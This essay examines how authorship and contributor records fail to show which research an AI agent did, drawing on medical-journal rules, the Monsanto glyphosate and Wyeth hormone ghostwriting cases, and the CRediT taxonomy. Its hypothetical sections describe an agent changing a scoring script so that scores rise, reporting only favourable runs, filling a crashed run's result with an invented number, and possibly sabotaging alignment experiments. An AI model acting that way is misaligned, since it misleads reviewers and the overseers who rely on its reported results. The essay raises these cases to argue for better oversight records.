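# Recording which parts of research an AI produced, and why oversight depends on it

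## Authorship, accountability and research done by AI

Contribution provenance is a record of who or what produced each part of a piece of research, and by what steps. For a long time, a list of names under the title was enough, perhaps with a note on who did what. Readers assumed that the people listed had done the work, or had at least worked alongside whoever did. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction, weaken that assumption. An agent can now plan an experiment, write and run the code, choose which results to report and draft the paper, and a person who did little of this can then sign it.

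### What a signature does

A name on a paper gives credit, which matters for careers and money. It also tells readers who will answer for the work if something looks wrong. In medicine the standard rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet all four of these conditions:

1. The person made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
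2. The person drafted the paper, or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content.
3. The person approved the final version.
4. The person agrees to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about its accuracy or integrity.

ICMJE expects each author to know which co-author is responsible for which other part of the work, and to have confidence in the integrity of what the co-authors did. The corresponding author, who deals with the journal, should stay available after publication to respond to critiques and requests for data. People who meet only some of the conditions for authorship, because they raised the money or edited the prose, belong in the acknowledgements.

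An AI system can analyse data and draft text with little trouble, but it cannot approve a manuscript or be accountable for it, and the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) excludes AI from authorship for those reasons. WAME's *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* adds that in most jurisdictions an author must be a legal person. ICMJE similarly reasons that a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, so humans are responsible for whatever they submit, including the parts a machine wrote.

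One can object that the accountability condition excludes AI by stipulation. If asked why a paper leaves out a dataset, a chatbot will produce a fluent answer, so in a sense it can account for itself. But it cannot face an investigation or lose a job over that answer, and the condition reserves authorship for those who can. That seems fair enough, since the condition is meant to give readers somebody to hold to account.

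On a strict reading, though, the rule can leave a paper with no author. If an agent runs a project from start to finish, it makes the substantial contribution and writes the draft, but it cannot approve the paper or be accountable for it. The person who commissioned the project can do both, but may not have contributed enough to the research, because ICMJE does not accept general supervision of a research group as sufficient on its own. In practice the person signs as author, and whether they deserve to depends on how much they did.

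### A project run by an agent

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a demonstration of a safety research project that Claude ran end to end. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked on one problem in parallel. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings in a common forum and tried again.

As a smaller example, suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicate and garbled web pages from the training data makes a small language model better at answering medical questions, and gives the job to a single AI agent.

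The researcher types three sentences. The agent has to turn these into a question that an experiment can answer, so it reads earlier papers, lists six hypotheses, drops five, and settles on a public set of 1,000 exam questions as the test. The introduction of the finished paper will present the surviving hypothesis as if it had been the plan all along. A reviewer sees neither the three sentences nor the five dropped ideas, and cannot tell whether the researcher or the agent chose the exam. (A different exam might have given a different answer.)

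The agent next writes scripts to clean the data, train the models and score their answers. The scoring script crashes on blank answers, so the agent changes it to skip them. Now a model that leaves the hard questions blank gets a better score than it should. If the researcher releases the code, the reviewer gets only the last version, which has no record of the crash, so skipping blanks looks like a considered choice.

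Suppose the agent then starts 60 runs over a weekend. Fourteen crash, and 20 use settings that the agent later abandons. The paper reports six runs, three with models trained on cleaned data and three with models trained on the original data. Reporting six out of 60 may be reasonable, or the agent may have kept changing the settings until the models trained on cleaned data did better. The reviewer doesn't know that there were 60 runs, so they can't judge how easily luck could have produced the result.

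After the runs finish, the agent chooses what to report. It compares the models on overall accuracy and on accuracy in each branch of medicine, finds that cleaning helped most in pharmacology, and puts that result in the abstract. The reviewer sees only the comparisons in the tables. Human researchers have long reported selectively too, but an agent can leave out dozens of results that no person has seen. When each run took someone an afternoon, there were fewer results to choose from, and someone had usually looked at the ones the paper left out.

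Last, the agent writes the draft from its notes and result files, and the researcher reads it, rewrites the abstract and signs it. The draft doesn't show which sentences the researcher checked against the files and which they accepted because they sounded right.

The reviewer may get an AI disclosure, the authors' own statement of how they used AI. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on this in January, and the new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, calls for users to name the tool and the purpose. The imaginary project could meet this with one sentence that names the model and gives the purpose as "data analysis and drafting". Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, reviewed the policies of publishers, societies and funders and found that they agree that AI is not an author, that humans stay responsible and that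 authors must disclose relevant use. Few of the policies call for authors to state which passages or pieces of code the AI produced, or whether anyone kept the prompts, the logs and the model version. A researcher could therefore comply in full without filling any of the gaps in this account.

### Four ways for a claim to be wrong

Below, a claim means a single checkable statement in a paper, such as a reported number or a conclusion. Suppose the imaginary paper wrongly claims that the model trained on cleaned data answered 81% of the exam questions correctly. The error could have arisen in several quite different ways.

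A reported score of 81% on a medical exam could be misleading because of an error in design, code or reasoning. For example, 300 of the exam questions might have been in the training data by accident. The run would still have taken place, and the paper would correctly report the 81% in the result file, but the model would be worse at medicine than the score suggests.

Misattribution means reporting a real number from the artifacts (the code, data, result files and logs behind a paper) as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. Here the 81% is the pharmacology score, while the overall score, two lines down in the same file, was 74%.

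Fabrication means reporting a result that no run produced. For example, a run crashes before scoring, and the agent fills the empty cell with 81% because the neighbouring cells hold similar numbers. People who accuse a scientist of fabrication usually mean that the scientist intended to deceive. This definition does not require intent, because a language model can write a plausible number where a measured one belongs without anything like a plan.

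Sabotage is the deliberate corruption of research by whoever is carrying it out. The 300 exam questions in the training data would be sabotage if the agent had put them there to make the method look good. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an essay on tracking how far AI companies automate their own research, raises the more worrying possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments, the studies meant to find out how to make such systems behave as people intend.

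A reviewer who has only the paper sees the same 81% in every case. Someone who has the artifacts can detect fabrication and misattribution much more easily, because they can look for the number and find it in the wrong place or nowhere. Errors take more work to find, since the checker has to read the code and data with some suspicion. Sabotage is even harder to detect because the final files may be identical to those left by an honest mistake. The checker might be able to tell the two apart by looking at what the agent did, when, and after seeing which results.

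### How much research AI does

Code is the easiest part to count. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports Google's own figures, which show that AI generated 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by spring 2026, with human developers reviewing it. At Anthropic the share was 80% in June 2026, according to The Next Web. These figures are a poor guide to how much of the research AI did, because writing code can be most of the typing in a project but very little of the thinking.

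OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can take on clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached this goal. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, but this is only partly reassuring, because an agent may have already selected the results they see. Later that month, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to track how much of AI research and development is done by AI. It also published a snapshot of its own numbers, one of which became the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure depends heavily on what the company counts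 as leading.

These are all companies' figures about themselves. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic, reviewing performance data and staff surveys and interviewing roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

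Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the team had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its readers are therefore better off than the reviewer of the imaginary paper, who doesn't know what is missing.

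Most of the evidence on AI use across science concerns writing. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, measured the rise in words typical of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) in biomedical papers, and concluded that 89% of papers showed the excess by the end of 2025. The study also found that LLMs were used in 68% of paragraphs in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections. A September preprint estimates that over half of recent astronomy papers had LLM assistance. A journal editor who blogs as telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, recommends that preprint and quotes its main caveat, that such estimates depend on how often the telltale words would have appeared if no LLM had been released, which nobody has been able to observe since November 2022.

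Word counts also cannot distinguish a scientist who had a chatbot polish the English from one who had an agent do the analysis. Disclosures in mathematics preprints are a more direct measure. In *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami reports for the research group Epoch AI that 6% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The true share is probably higher, since this figure counts only authors who chose to mention AI's contribution.

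### Who can answer for the work

Reviewers depend on being able to ask researchers about their choices, such as why they left out an exam. On a human team, the student who left it out may remember the reason, or may find it in an old notebook and discover that it was a bad one. If an AI agent left it out, the session has ended by the time the reviewer asks. The researcher can give the paper to the model in a new session and ask, and the model will supply a reason. But unless it also has the records of the original work, it is inferring that reason from the paper, which the reviewer could have done without it.

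So the person who signed has to answer the question, and may not know the answer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work, which is sensible, but a person can monitor a pipeline without knowing why one number in it is 81%.

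AI also does some of the reviewing. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. The Next Web reports that, in a retrospective analysis, this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai site. That makes it well worth having, but someone else would still have needed to catch the other two thirds or so.

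Professors have long signed for work they did not do themselves, so the problem is only partly new. The head of a large laboratory may know no more about a given table than a researcher who had an agent produce it. But the head can ask the postdoc, who can ask the technician, and both were there and have reputations to lose. ICMJE relies on this when it expects authors to know who did which part. When an agent did the work, the person who signed has no such person to ask.

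The editors make humans responsible for all of the work, which settles who takes the blame, but the person who signs for it may still not know how it was done. This matters well beyond journals. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. If they rely on experiments that agents ran, they need someone who can explain how the results were produced, and a manager who accepts full responsibility for those results may not be able to.

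## How ghostwriting hid who wrote what: the glyphosate and hormone therapy papers

A paper is ghostwritten when someone who did substantial work on it is not named as an author. Scientists were signing other people's work long before AI agents existed. The public can see how it was done in two cases, because people who blamed a product for their cancer sued its manufacturer and their lawyers obtained the company's internal emails.

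### The Roundup review

In April 2000, the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. Its authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and two toxicologists, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of Cantox Health Sciences International in Canada. None of them worked for Monsanto. They concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans under present and expected conditions of use. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for many discussions, and listed "key personnel" who gave scientific support.

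Monsanto's staff described the work differently among themselves. In an email of 25 May 2000, quoted in The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025), the government affairs official Lisa Drake praised seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". Some of that writing may have gone into a companion paper on environmental effects. Drake expected the review to become the standard reference on glyphosate safety. Monsanto planned to use it to defend Roundup and to compete with makers of generic versions.

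The more damaging email came 15 years later, in February 2015, when Monsanto expected the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, to classify glyphosate as a possible or probable carcinogen and wanted papers to counter the finding. *Roundup litigation discovery documents* (Krimsky and Gillam, 2018) reproduces the proposal by the Monsanto scientist William Heydens. Outside experts would handle only the contested areas, and Monsanto would "ghost-write" the sections on exposure, toxicology and genetic toxicology. To keep the cost down, Monsanto staff would do the writing and the outsiders "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens reminded colleagues that they had handled the Williams, Kroes and Munro paper the same way.

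That email became public in March 2017, in the lawsuits over Roundup and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The email is strong evidence because the 2000 paper lists Heydens among the Monsanto scientists who helped, but it is one informal sentence written 15 years after the events. Neither email shows who wrote which section, or how much the three authors changed. New York Medical College looked into the matter in 2017 and found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its policy against signing ghostwritten papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Kroes and Munro had died by then, and Williams has not answered questions from the journal or Retraction Watch.

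People went on citing the paper. Alexander Kaurov, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced its use and summarise their results in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, published in Undark. The ghostwritten paper ranks in the top 0.1% of academic literature on glyphosate by citations, and the vast majority of papers that cite it do not mention its questionable origins. Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without a caveat even after 2017. Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but higher-level editors kept it out. They defended using the paper partly on the grounds that no journal had retracted it.

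The journal had apparently not retracted the glyphosate paper earlier because nobody had asked it to. Kaurov and Oreskes had assumed that others already had, and Kaurov suggested in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* that everyone may have thought somebody else would. They wrote to the journal in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, its co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that he had not directly received a complaint before, and he completed the investigation in a month.

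The journal retracted the paper in November 2025. In the retraction notice, van den Berg objected that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies when others existed, and that they might have received undisclosed payment. Most of the concerns, though, were about Monsanto employees who had apparently helped write the paper without being credited as authors. Van den Berg wrote that it was unclear which parts the employees wrote, and that this "creates uncertainty about the integrity of the conclusions drawn" (quoted on the blog *Food Politics*, Nestle, 2026).

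Contribution provenance is meant to solve this problem. If readers knew that Monsanto's staff had drafted the exposure assessment and nothing else, they could treat that part with caution and rely on the rest. Without such a record, they have to be equally suspicious of all 49 pages, including any that Williams wrote alone.

By June 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating two more glyphosate reviews, a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 paper by Helmut Greim and colleagues. In the 2015 email, Heydens had suggested Greim, Kier and Kirkland as possible signatories. In Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper and points out that it names the two authors as solely responsible for the writing.

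Krimsky and Gillam found a 2015 memo in which David Saltmiras, a Monsanto toxicologist, reported having ghostwritten the Greim paper. But Saltmiras was one of its four named authors, as Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, pointed out when it called the allegations "absurd". A named author can't be a ghostwriter in the strict sense. Still, if Saltmiras wrote nearly all of the paper, readers would have been badly wrong about what the other three contributed, and could not have found out from the list of authors.

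### How Wyeth's articles on hormone therapy came about

The public record on Roundup consists largely of people at Monsanto mentioning the work in passing, whereas about 1,500 documents cover how the hormone therapy articles were produced. They come from litigation against the drug company Wyeth by more than 14,000 plaintiffs who developed breast cancer while taking Prempro, a combined hormone pill for menopause. A judge released the documents in July 2009 after *PLoS Medicine* and The New York Times intervened. Fugh-Berman (2010) used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* to reconstruct how Wyeth's articles came about. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation but received no payment for the paper.

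Wyeth worked mainly with DesignWrite, a company that planned and wrote medical publications. DesignWrite helped Wyeth decide which data to present, recruited the academics who would be named as authors, and chose the journals. Its writers sent Wyeth a first draft and worked the company's comments into a second. The academic received the paper only after Wyeth had approved this second draft. DesignWrite worked any comments from the academic into a third draft, then helped to submit the paper. It charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials, and $20,000 (later $25,000) for a review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics.

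Sometimes a manuscript was reviewed and approved before it had a named author. *Ghostwriting*, by the *PLoS Medicine* editors (2009), quotes a November 2003 email in which a DesignWrite writer thanked everyone who had reviewed and approved a group of manuscripts. One of them, on bone, still had no author, and the writer needed a name before it could go any further.

Some academics signed without objecting, but others asked for changes. Sandra Leiblum, whom DesignWrite had invited to co-author a review on menopause and sexuality, asked whether she would be more of an editor than the main writer. She complained about factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones, and agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made the many changes she requested. Another academic tried to get the ghostwriter listed as a co-author but failed. In general, the companies accepted revisions that kept the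 marketing message. One author wanted to shorten a paper on bone loss and aim it at practising doctors. People at the planning meeting had no objection, provided that the paper still described hormone therapy as the most cost-effective way to prevent bone loss in women entering menopause.

So an academic could do real work on one of these articles without controlling its purpose. Leiblum's corrections presumably made her article more accurate, but others had picked the subject and written the outline. A careful editor will notice a wrong sentence more easily than a topic missing from the draft.

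Of the harms of hormone therapy, Wyeth most wanted to play down breast cancer. Notes from a planning meeting in 2000 list John Eden as the suggested author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two kinds of hormone in Prempro, cause the disease. DesignWrite told the ghostwriter to discuss "why progestins may not be responsible". The article appeared in 2003 and described the results of epidemiological studies as inconsistent. The Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, had already found in 2002 that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke.

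Ghostwritten articles also continued to defend hormone therapy's value for the heart after a 1998 trial found that it did not prevent heart attacks and similar events in women who already had cardiovascular disease. Others suggested that it could prevent Alzheimer's disease, an unapproved use. One, published in 2002, suggested starting treatment as early as possible after menopause for this purpose. Later analyses of the Women's Health Initiative found that the therapy increased the risk of dementia.

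Ghostwriting also extended to reports of clinical trials. In 2003 DesignWrite relayed a request from the marketing team to leave metabolic data out of the lead paper on a new hormone combination. Including the data would cause "labeling problems" and prevent Wyeth from using the paper for promotion.

DesignWrite's ghostwriters also answered peer reviewers' comments. When one reviewer wanted to change a sentence that cast doubt on hormone therapy's link with breast cancer, the ghostwriters replied that the change was not justified. In 2001 Wyeth ran an expert forum on breast health and turned it into a supplement to a medical journal. The forum, the supplement and its accreditation as medical education cost $413,140.60, and the supplement went to 128,000 physicians. It acknowledged an unrestricted educational grant from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite.

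### What the outside name was for

DesignWrite told Wyeth that doctors relied heavily on journal articles for credible information about products. A doctor who would dismiss a Wyeth brochure on breast cancer might well believe the same paragraphs under a professor's name. Monsanto's scientists could likewise have written a safety review under their own names, but the company wanted an assessment "by independent experts", the phrase used in Drake's email.

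Putting a professor's name on the articles made them look respectable and also removed the reader's reason to look for what was missing. Many sentences in the hormone reviews are hard to call false. For example, the observational studies of breast cancer really had given mixed results. The influence lay in which studies an article discussed, how harshly it criticised the unwelcome ones, and which question it set out to answer. Readers would have asked about those choices if they had known that Wyeth had commissioned the article. Trusting the professor, they might instead have checked a reference or two and found nothing wrong.

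Readers could learn little from the article about who had written it, and peer reviewers saw the same names as everyone else. Detailed records of who had done what existed all along. DesignWrite could hardly have run its business without them, because it had to track drafts, comments, authors and invoices. Doctors saw none of these records until the lawsuits, years after they had read the articles, and in the Roundup case the records took 17 years to come out.

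### How common ghost authorship is

In 2010 Fugh-Berman wrote that nobody knew how many medical articles were ghostwritten or how many academics took part. The documents give a rough sense of scale for one company, DesignWrite. It produced over 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products between 1997 and 2003, and its website claimed that over 12 years it had planned, created or managed 500 clinical papers for all its clients. "Managed" could cover ordinary editorial help, so 500 is not a count of ghostwritten papers. Fugh-Berman also lists documented ghostwriting for other drugs, including the antidepressants Paxil and Zoloft and the painkiller Vioxx.

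This evidence is a poor basis for estimating how common ghostwriting is overall. The known cases come mostly from lawsuits, and people sue over products that they think have hurt them. Companies with such products may have had more reason than most to hire ghostwriters, or they may have acted like other companies and been found out only because lawsuits exposed their emails. Surveys of authors probably give a minimum, because they depend on people admitting to something they tried to hide. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how research is done, told the news agency AFP that there must be many such papers but that they are very hard to find without going deep into litigation records, as TerraDaily reported after the Roundup retraction.

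### Retracting a paper for hidden authorship alone

Bayer says that Monsanto's involvement in the Roundup review "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the acknowledgements disclosed it properly. It also cites the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which looked at the allegations in 2017. EFSA said its experts were "under no illusion" about the links because the paper acknowledged Monsanto's help in providing unpublished studies. It added that the disputed reviews were two of about 700 toxicology references in its assessment.

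EFSA's reply is good evidence that the paper did not mislead EFSA, whose staff routinely read industry toxicology. It is weaker as a defence of the disclosure, because a reader can know that a company supplied the studies without suspecting that it may also have written the text. Matheson (2016), in *Medical Writing*, argues that an article should display the most important facts about its origins most prominently. If Heydens described the drafting correctly, thanking Monsanto for "many other discussions" falls far short of that standard.

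The fullest case against the retraction comes from Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, an editorial of July 2026 with 66 signatories. Christopher Borgert, the pharmacologist who organised it, has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer. The editorial makes three main points:

- The retraction notice identifies no fraud and no flaw in the paper's methods or conclusions.
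- The cancer studies that the authors left out belonged to Monsanto's competitors. Monsanto could not share them, and the paper disclosed this.
- Later reviewers who did have access to all the data reached similar conclusions.

The signatories conclude that retracting a paper without scientific flaws is censorship, and that the proper answer would have been a scientific rebuttal.

The argument would have real force if the paper had reported an experiment, because another laboratory could give the same doses to the same kind of rat and see whether the result held up, whoever had written the first report. But a review article offers no new measurements. It adds somebody's judgement about which studies to include, which to believe and what they amount to together. People cited Williams, Kroes and Munro because they thought they were getting the judgement of three independent scientists. If Monsanto's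 staff made those choices, readers got the company's judgement instead, even if every sentence in the review is accurate.

Readers can't tell from the published paper, for example, why the studies were omitted. Perhaps the authors wanted all the cancer data and could get only Monsanto's, as Borgert and colleagues maintain. Or perhaps Monsanto's staff assembled the evidence and the authors never considered what else there might be. The text and disclosure could have been the same either way.

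The editorial's point about later reviews is stronger, but not all the reviews it lists support it equally well. One is the 2015 paper by Greim and colleagues that Taylor & Francis was investigating, and Greim signed the editorial. Another is a 2016 review by four expert panels. Its declaration of interests stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the panels' manuscripts before submission, but Krimsky and Gillam quote emails in which Heydens tells the company managing the project about edits to a draft and what should stay or could go. The regulators' assessments are much stronger evidence, since Borgert and colleagues say that agencies evaluate the data independently and do not rely on secondary reviews.

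The 2000 paper may well have reached the right conclusion. The regulators mostly agree with it about the hazard, although IARC classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015, and van den Berg took no position on the question in the notice. But if the regulators are right, that is a reason to cite them, and it does not make the 2000 review an independent opinion. Someone who counts five favourable reviews without knowing that one company helped produce three of them will be too confident in the reviews' conclusion.

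Borgert and colleagues do not apply their own standard very consistently. They want people to judge the review on its science, whoever drafted it. Yet they criticize Kaurov and Oreskes because the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for their study, neither is a toxicologist, and Oreskes has reported links to the litigation industry. Those may be fair things for a reader to know, but Monsanto's critics likewise wanted to know who produced the review and who paid for it.

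The editorial's criticism of procedure is stronger. Its signatories say that van den Berg apparently never contacted the Monsanto scientists thanked by name in the paper, or a colleague of Munro's also mentioned there, and relied on the silence of one retired author. Some of those people might have kept drafts, which could have allowed the journal to publish a correction setting out who wrote what. That would have been more useful to readers than a retraction. There is a precedent from 2018, when three other glyphosate papers on which Williams was an author received lengthy corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's role.

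In Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), Borgert concedes that in a case where Monsanto employees wrote the paper and outsiders only signed it, the employees probably should have been authors, even by the standards of the time. He would not call it ghostwriting, because the paper acknowledged them, and he regards such cases as differences in judgement without serious ethical consequences. He also said he would expect Monsanto's employees to have given such a review's authors written summaries of the studies. Someone who knows the industry probably sees it that way too, but a farmer or a Wikipedia editor would not have read the acknowledgements that way.

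On balance, the retraction seems defensible. The journal could not say whose judgement the review contained, and a review contains little else that a journal can vouch for. The case for retraction would be stronger if the editor had first asked everyone who might know. The *PLoS Medicine* editors wanted a harsher rule, requiring journals to immediately retract any paper whose authors are shown to have hidden a medical writer's inappropriate involvement. Van den Berg has told Retraction Watch that the journal will not reverse the retraction.

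### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it fails

In the last section's imaginary project, a researcher rewrote the abstract of an agent's paper and signed it, which is roughly what Heydens described. The researcher could correct what was on the page, as Leiblum did, but was unlikely to notice what the agent had left out. Readers who learn that an agent did an unknown share of the work are in van den Berg's position. If they can't tell which parts the agent produced, any doubt about its reliability extends to the whole paper.

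The comparison is weaker when it comes to motive. DesignWrite's writers worked for Wyeth, which wanted to sell hormones. Readers who know this can check a hormone review for missing evidence on breast cancer, and they needn't worry much that it exaggerates the risk. An AI agent that reviews the same literature may have no sponsor and no stake in the answer. If its search tool fails, it might miss a study on breast cancer and also one on bone fractures.

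That is better in one respect, since errors without a common direction may partly cancel out across many papers, unlike Wyeth's, which all leaned the same way. It can be worse for the reader of a single paper, who can't work out which mistakes to look for just from knowing that an AI wrote it. Doctors would have learned a great deal about what to look for from seeing Wyeth's name on the hormone reviews.

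Errors made without a motive are not necessarily random, either. Kaurov pointed out to AgFunderNews that AI models train on Wikipedia and inherit its biases. Wikipedia cited the Roundup review for years without mentioning its origins. A model trained on those articles could repeat the review's conclusion to a farmer or a regulator without anyone intending it, and Monsanto's staff would still be influencing the answer 25 years later.

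The person who gives the agent its instructions may also have a motive. A drug company could tell an agent to write a review that casts doubt on a link between its drug and breast cancer, much as DesignWrite told its ghostwriter to do, and then find a professor to sign it. This would differ from the earlier ghostwriting mainly in being cheaper. Heydens's proposal was partly about saving money, and Wyeth paid up to $25,000 an article. An agent can produce a draft for a small fraction of that, so a company that once had to choose which messages deserved a review could afford one for every message. AI companies also have an interest in the result when they use their own models to write up research on those models' safety, even if the models themselves have no motive.

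Legal discovery might also uncover less if an AI agent did the writing. Ghostwriting at Monsanto and Wyeth came to light because it took many people, and people who work together write to each other to assign tasks, congratulate the team and remind colleagues how they handled the last paper. Lawyers could also depose people who had worked on the hormone articles. A researcher working alone with an agent has no colleagues to email, and no court can usefully put the agent under oath. If the researcher deletes the record of the session, there may be no other evidence of what the agent wrote.

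Few authors who use AI are hiding anything on Wyeth's scale, and many disclose it. Contributor-role statements, which list what each author did, were also meant to expose hidden writers, but the *PLoS Medicine* editors complained in 2009 that those involved were sidestepping such measures. Even willing disclosure can leave it unclear who wrote what. Borgert and colleagues state at the end of their editorial on the Roundup review that they used AI to help search for articles, to check grammar and spelling, and to assemble their summaries of various issues "into an initial rough draft". This is more candid than the acknowledgements in the 2000 paper, but readers still can't tell from it which of the editorial's sentences began with one of its 66 signatories and which began with the AI.

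## Lists of contributor roles and of AI tasks

In 1997 Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, and two colleagues proposed that journals name contributors instead of authors and describe what each had done. According to *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms*, an interview study that also covers the history of the idea, they thought authorship was diluting accountability and denying some people deserved recognition. A contributor would be anyone who had done a substantial part of the work and took responsibility for that part, even if they had written none of the paper. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who had organised and overseen the project and double-checked its integrity.

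Under this scheme, DesignWrite's writers would have qualified as contributors to the hormone therapy articles, although Wyeth might still have left them off the list. An AI agent couldn't be a contributor because it can't take responsibility for its work, so the list would omit that work.

Journals kept their authors, but more and more of them also print a contributor-role statement.

### The 14 roles of CRediT

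Authors sometimes describe their contributions to a paper in their own words, but many now use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of 14 kinds of contribution. CRediT began at a 2012 workshop held by the Wellcome Trust and Harvard, came into general use in 2015, and became a US national standard in 2022.

*Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) defines each role and lists tasks that belong to it. Five roles cover the research itself: conceptualization (the ideas and goals), methodology (the design), investigation (running the experiments or collecting the evidence), formal analysis (statistics and other computation) and validation (checking that the results can be reproduced). Software, data curation and visualization cover the code, looking after the data, and the charts. There are two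 writing roles, one for the original draft and one for review and editing. Supervision, project administration, resources and funding acquisition cover running the project.

To fill in a statement, a team puts names against the roles on the list. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. According to Dublin Core's *Contributor Roles Taxonomy*, teams can also choose to mark each person's part in a role as lead, equal or supporting. In *Managing and submitting article information using CRediT and tenzing*, Kovacs describes tenzing, a free web application that turns a shared spreadsheet into a finished statement. A team can fill in the spreadsheet at the start of a project, when people can still argue about who will do what, and can include people who won't be authors. CRediT does not determine who deserves to be an author.

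Hosseini and colleagues report that about 849,000 papers from 2024 used CRediT, which is 22.5% of those whose full text could be searched in one large database. Many journals record the roles only in a sentence at the end of the article, where databases can't easily use them. In 2026 Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers of most journal articles, updated its format so that publishers can include the roles (Clark, 2026, *Schema 5.5 now available*). In November the research database OpenAlex began to record them for about 3 million works, so people can now ask questions they couldn't before, such as which papers a given person did the methodology on (Jason, 2026, *OpenAlex now shows who did what on a paper*).

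### How accurate the statements are

*Beyond authorship* (2025), a study of contributions in the journal *PLOS ONE*, notes that editors often struggle to verify the contributor roles that authors declare. Editors have little to check these declarations against, though a few researchers have looked for independent evidence of who did the work.

Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, inferred who had written parts of a paper from its LaTeX files. LaTeX is a typesetting system that many scientists write in. Its users define their own shorthand commands, called macros, and carry them from paper to paper. If a new paper contains a macro that only one of its co-authors has used before, that person probably wrote some of it. The team compared the macros with 1,276 contributor-role statements from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS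 ONE*. On average, 88% of the people identified as writers from their macros had declared a writing role, but this method identified only 69% of the people who had declared one.

So people who left a trace in the text had usually declared a writing role. Those who declared a writing role but left no trace are harder to interpret. Some may have written plain prose that needed no macros, or commented on a printout, and others may have claimed a role for very little work. Yang and colleagues used the statements to test the macros, so their comparison can't show which was wrong when the two disagreed. Their only direct evidence was editing histories from the online editor Overleaf, which they had for two papers. The macro estimates correlated moderately with the number of edits each author made (r = 0.50), but with 14 data points that could be chance.

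Code usually leaves a better trace, because a shared repository stores each change with the name of the account that made it. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025) examined a sample of 200 people who had contributed to a paper's code but did not appear to be among its authors. Some probably were authors whose accounts the study had failed to match to a name, but 78 were not, and 59 of those had contributed code rather than documentation or other changes. A statement that lists only authors omits these people, though some of them may have deserved no more than an acknowledgement.

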